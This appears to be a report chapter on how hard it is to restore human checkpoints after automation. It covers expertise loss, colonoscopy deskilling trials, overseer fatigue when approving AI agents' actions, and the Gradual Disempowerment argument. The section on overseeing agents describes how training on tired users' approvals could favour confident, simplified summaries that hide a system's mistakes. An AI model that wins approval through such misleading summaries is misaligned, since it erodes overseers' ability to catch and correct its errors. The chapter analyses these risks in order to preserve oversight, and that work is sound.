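A software firm that has switched off an approval can switch it back on in a day, though the best-known report of a firm doing this, about Amazon, is disputed. A checkpoint can sometimes be restored even after decades. In 2026 the US aviation regulator withdrew a 40-year-old exemption that had let some small Cessna jets fly with a single pilot. Operators could look for second pilots because the rest of aviation still trains them. An industry that has automated a task everywhere has no such supply of trained people. It also builds up switching costs around the automated system, and this lock-in makes it harder to bring the person back.

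### What builds up after the person leaves

Suppose the firm in the earlier removal example has dropped its reviewers, who cost $2.50 an item and caught 60% of errors. The firm bears $300 of the damage from each error that gets through, so if removing the reviewers cost nothing, it saved money once the machine's error rate fell below about 1.4%.

Now the error rate rises, perhaps because the software is processing cases unlike those it was trained on. If hiring, training and redesign would cost $20 million, the firm gains from bringing reviewers back only when the rate passes 2.5%. If the new reviewers catch half as many errors as the old ones, the rate has to pass 5%. At 4%, this firm would stay automated, even though a firm that had never removed its reviewers would keep them. Yet even the weaker check would be worth $12 an item to society.

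The rest of the process also adapts to the machine, as AT&T's numbering and billing did. In the earlier AT&T illustration, putting a person back into one step of a fully automated activity would cost 25 cents, because the firm would lose both the 10 cents the machine saves and the 15 cents saved by matching methods.

Speed also makes a checkpoint harder to restore. At the software company whose managers ordered a doubling of output, people reviewed 68% of changes by April 2026, down from 89%. To return to 89% at the current volume, staff would have to do about 31% more reviews than they do now, and there are already about twice as many changes per reviewer as before. On the New York Stock Exchange, orders that once took ten seconds now take less than one. A specialist could approve each trade again only if the exchange gave up the speed its customers expect.

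Competition may also have passed the firm's saving of $0.70 an item on to customers through lower prices. If so, a firm that brings back its reviewers when its rivals don't must charge more than they do or accept a lower profit. It may not gain much legal protection either, once similar firms have no reviewers.

### Where would the next experts come from?

A firm can buy equipment quickly, but people take years to learn to judge difficult work. Catalini and colleagues describe two ways automation could use up the supply of people able to check it.

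They call one of these the Missing Junior Loop. Junior staff learn by doing routine work beside experts, who show them which details matter. Firms that automate the routine work remove this training. In the model, the stock of human experience, *S*, changes at the rate

*δT*<sub>e</sub><sup>*γ*</sup>(*T*<sub>m</sub> + *σT*<sub>sim</sub>)<sup>1−*γ*</sup> − *dS*.

Here *T*<sub>e</sub> is time in education, *T*<sub>m</sub> is time spent doing the work, and *T*<sub>sim</sub> is time in simulated practice. The parameter *σ*, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the simulation matches real work. A higher *γ* means theory matters more and practice less. The parameter *δ* sets the speed of learning, and *d* is the rate at which experience fades.

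Suppose, with invented numbers, that theory and practice matter equally, experience fades at 10% a year, and automation removes 90% of the practice. Experience then settles at about 32% of its old level, the square root of one tenth. But it is still at 73% after five years, so an employer might not notice the problem until many of the people who could train replacements had left. If simulation fills the lost hours and each simulated hour is worth half a real one, experience settles at 74% instead.

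The other mechanism is the Codifier's Curse. When an expert corrects a machine's output, the firm can record the correction and use it to train the machine. A lawyer who fixes the same kind of faulty clause fifty times has supplied fifty training examples. Experts as a group might stay valuable longer if they refused this work, but each one gains by accepting the fee, because a competitor would otherwise sell the same knowledge.

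If the machine learns what the expert knew, losing the expert's check may do little harm. The danger is that the recorded corrections cover only the common cases, while the people who could handle the rare ones retire.

Catalini and colleagues model both mechanisms but don't estimate either. For the Missing Junior Loop, they cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. This finding supports the first step of the loop, but it doesn't show that fewer people later become good enough to check the machine.

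### Do experienced doctors lose their skill?

The best measurements of skill loss come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI. Zhou (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the researchers compared only examinations without AI, 795 from the three months before the change and 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though the true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each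 of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

In a separate eye-tracking study, doctors' eyes travelled less far across the image when they had the software's help, which suggests a possible cause of the decline. But the Polish study can't establish that AI caused all of it. The patients before and after the change differed in sex and in how many had sedation. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but others may have remained. The researchers also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at every centre, but by very different amounts.

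A later trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. They worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
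|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well in the last phase as in the first. The software helped them while it was on but did not leave them clearly better or worse afterward.

The result for experienced doctors doesn't rule out a decline, because its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. AI also hadn't improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it much. Among the less experienced doctors, three performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

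Both studies could be right. When the Polish doctors' unaided detection fell, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. If so, an employer that restored a checkpoint could expect its experienced staff to regain their skill with practice.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found no decline in doctors' unaided detection of adenomas over three years at one centre, and those who were already good at it improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the software's developers were part of the research team. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result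 as an early signal and concludes that the size and duration of any such effect remain unknown.

These studies mostly concern people who learned the work before the software arrived, and there is less evidence on trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but they studied only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. AI helped the doctors while they used it, but the review does not show how well people trained this way will later work alone, which matters most for the Missing Junior Loop.

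### Does overseeing AI weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. An operator who supervises a reliable machine gets little practice, but must take over in the rare cases that demand the most skill.

AI agents add to the difficulty because their users must judge a long stream of plans, actions and results while trying to finish their own task. Developers may also train later systems on users' approvals. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, this training can favour confident, simplified summaries that make the later systems' mistakes harder to notice.

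Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the software and the job. Developers could ask users to record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, and could group related actions so that people review them together. Employers could have staff regularly do the underlying task without AI, rotate them between assisted and unassisted work, and limit long sessions. They could also bar people from giving approvals they benefit from. A reviewer who missed planted errors would get a break, a different task or retraining.

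These measures have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the metric without checking any better. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, which gives a developer that competes on user satisfaction a reason not to build them.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while it is running. This difference may make adaptation harder, but it doesn't mean adaptation will fail. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions by hand yet interrupt the agent more often, which may be a sign of adaptation. Some of the evidence for decline comes from developers' accounts of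 their own experience and from brain recordings of people writing essays, so we still don't know how large the effect is on people who supervise agents.

Another objection is that better-aligned AI, meaning AI that more reliably does what people intend, will make vigilant oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that flexible systems will always fail in some situations. In the removal example, society was better off without the reviewer at an error rate of 0.2%, so fading skill would matter little there, but it would matter a great deal if errors remain common or disastrous.

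### Could the loss become irreversible?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the problem from single jobs to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work. Firms need employees and customers with wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI does most of this work, people lose much of that leverage, even if they keep the right to vote.

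This can happen even if no AI system seeks power. A firm that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to one that delegates more, and a government may fear falling behind a rival state. People may also stop investing in a skill because they expect machines to replace it, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". This could shrink the supply of experts even before firms automate the junior jobs, and the shortage would then give employers another reason to automate.

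The loss could become irreversible because people would have to undo it through the same institutions in which they had lost influence. If voters wanted a law that returned important decisions to people, companies that had grown rich from automation could spend more on lobbying against it, while workers could no longer threaten an effective strike. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would also depend less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, and argue that the loss of human influence could end in human extinction.

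They expect laws that require human oversight to serve mostly as stopgaps, because firms gain more by evading a rule when it costs more to follow. The mortgage companies' practice of signing affidavits without reading them fits that prediction.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice the danger and act together to stop it. They reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both policy and public opinion. They also doubt that institutions would keep one another in check. If the state supported people who had lost their wages, for example, those people would depend on the state while having less economic power over it.

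A stronger objection is that, by their own figures, labour's share of US income has stayed near 60% for more than a century, despite repeated waves of automation. They answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may replace human thinking almost everywhere. Their argument depends heavily on that prediction.

The railway and airline cases also show that competition doesn't always remove people. Airlines still carry two pilots because their competitors must do the same. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such rules work poorly unless most countries adopt them. This is a serious problem for armies and for software that firms can sell from anywhere, but less serious for a railway, whose competitors must run trains in the same country. Their paper explains how removal could become irreversible, but gives no probability or timetable.

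### Keeping the option to return

Required manual practice is the most direct protection against skill loss. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* notes that pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot, and recommends similar practice for office workers who use AI. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures.

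The study was small and did not test a practice programme, but it suggests that practice should include the judgements people stop making, as well as the physical task. An insurance doctor who only practised filling in decision forms would not stay good at judging whether a treatment was necessary. The doctor would also need to practise reading whole files without the software's summary.

The evidence on rotating staff between assisted and unassisted work is mixed. The Polish doctors alternated between the two and their unaided detection still fell, but Okumura and colleagues found no decline at a centre that also used both methods. The Norwegian results are a hint that longer periods without AI might work better, but nobody has compared different schedules. An employer that rotates its staff should therefore measure their unaided performance.

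Having people check a sample costs much less than having them review everything. If the firm in the removal example had people check a random 1% of its million items at $2 each, it would spend about $20,000 a year. Reviewers who caught 60% of errors would find about 60 a year at a 1% error rate and 120 at 2%, so a doubling of the error rate should become clear within months. But at five minutes per check, the sample would provide only about half of one full-time job, compared with nearly fifty under full review. The firm could therefore use sampling to learn that it needs reviewers again, but not to keep enough of them practiced.

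Elections show that people who normally check only a sample can go back to checking everything when the work is easy to learn. In a risk-limiting audit, officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count, and examine more ballots if the sample doesn't support the result. Georgia's 2020 presidential race was so close that officials counted all of the roughly five million ballots by hand within a week. They confirmed the winner and found several thousand ballots missing from the first count. Georgia could do this because it had kept the paper ballots and could quickly teach people to count them, whereas a hospital couldn't train new radiologists that quickly.

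Removing a checkpoint for a fixed term gives an organisation a date on which to reconsider. Zhou's unit at Stanford did something similar when it tried colonoscopy software for three months. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with the software and 41.8% without it, and the unit stopped using the software. It could easily return to its earlier practice because the doctors had stayed in place throughout the trial.

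An end date on a checkpoint's removal gives much weaker protection once the workers have gone. Most locomotive firemen's jobs never came back, even though the arbitration award that removed them expired in 1966. The track-inspection waiver is better designed in this respect because too many defects automatically bring back the old schedule. But a regulator that approves a temporary removal should also require the employer to keep enough trained people to reverse it.
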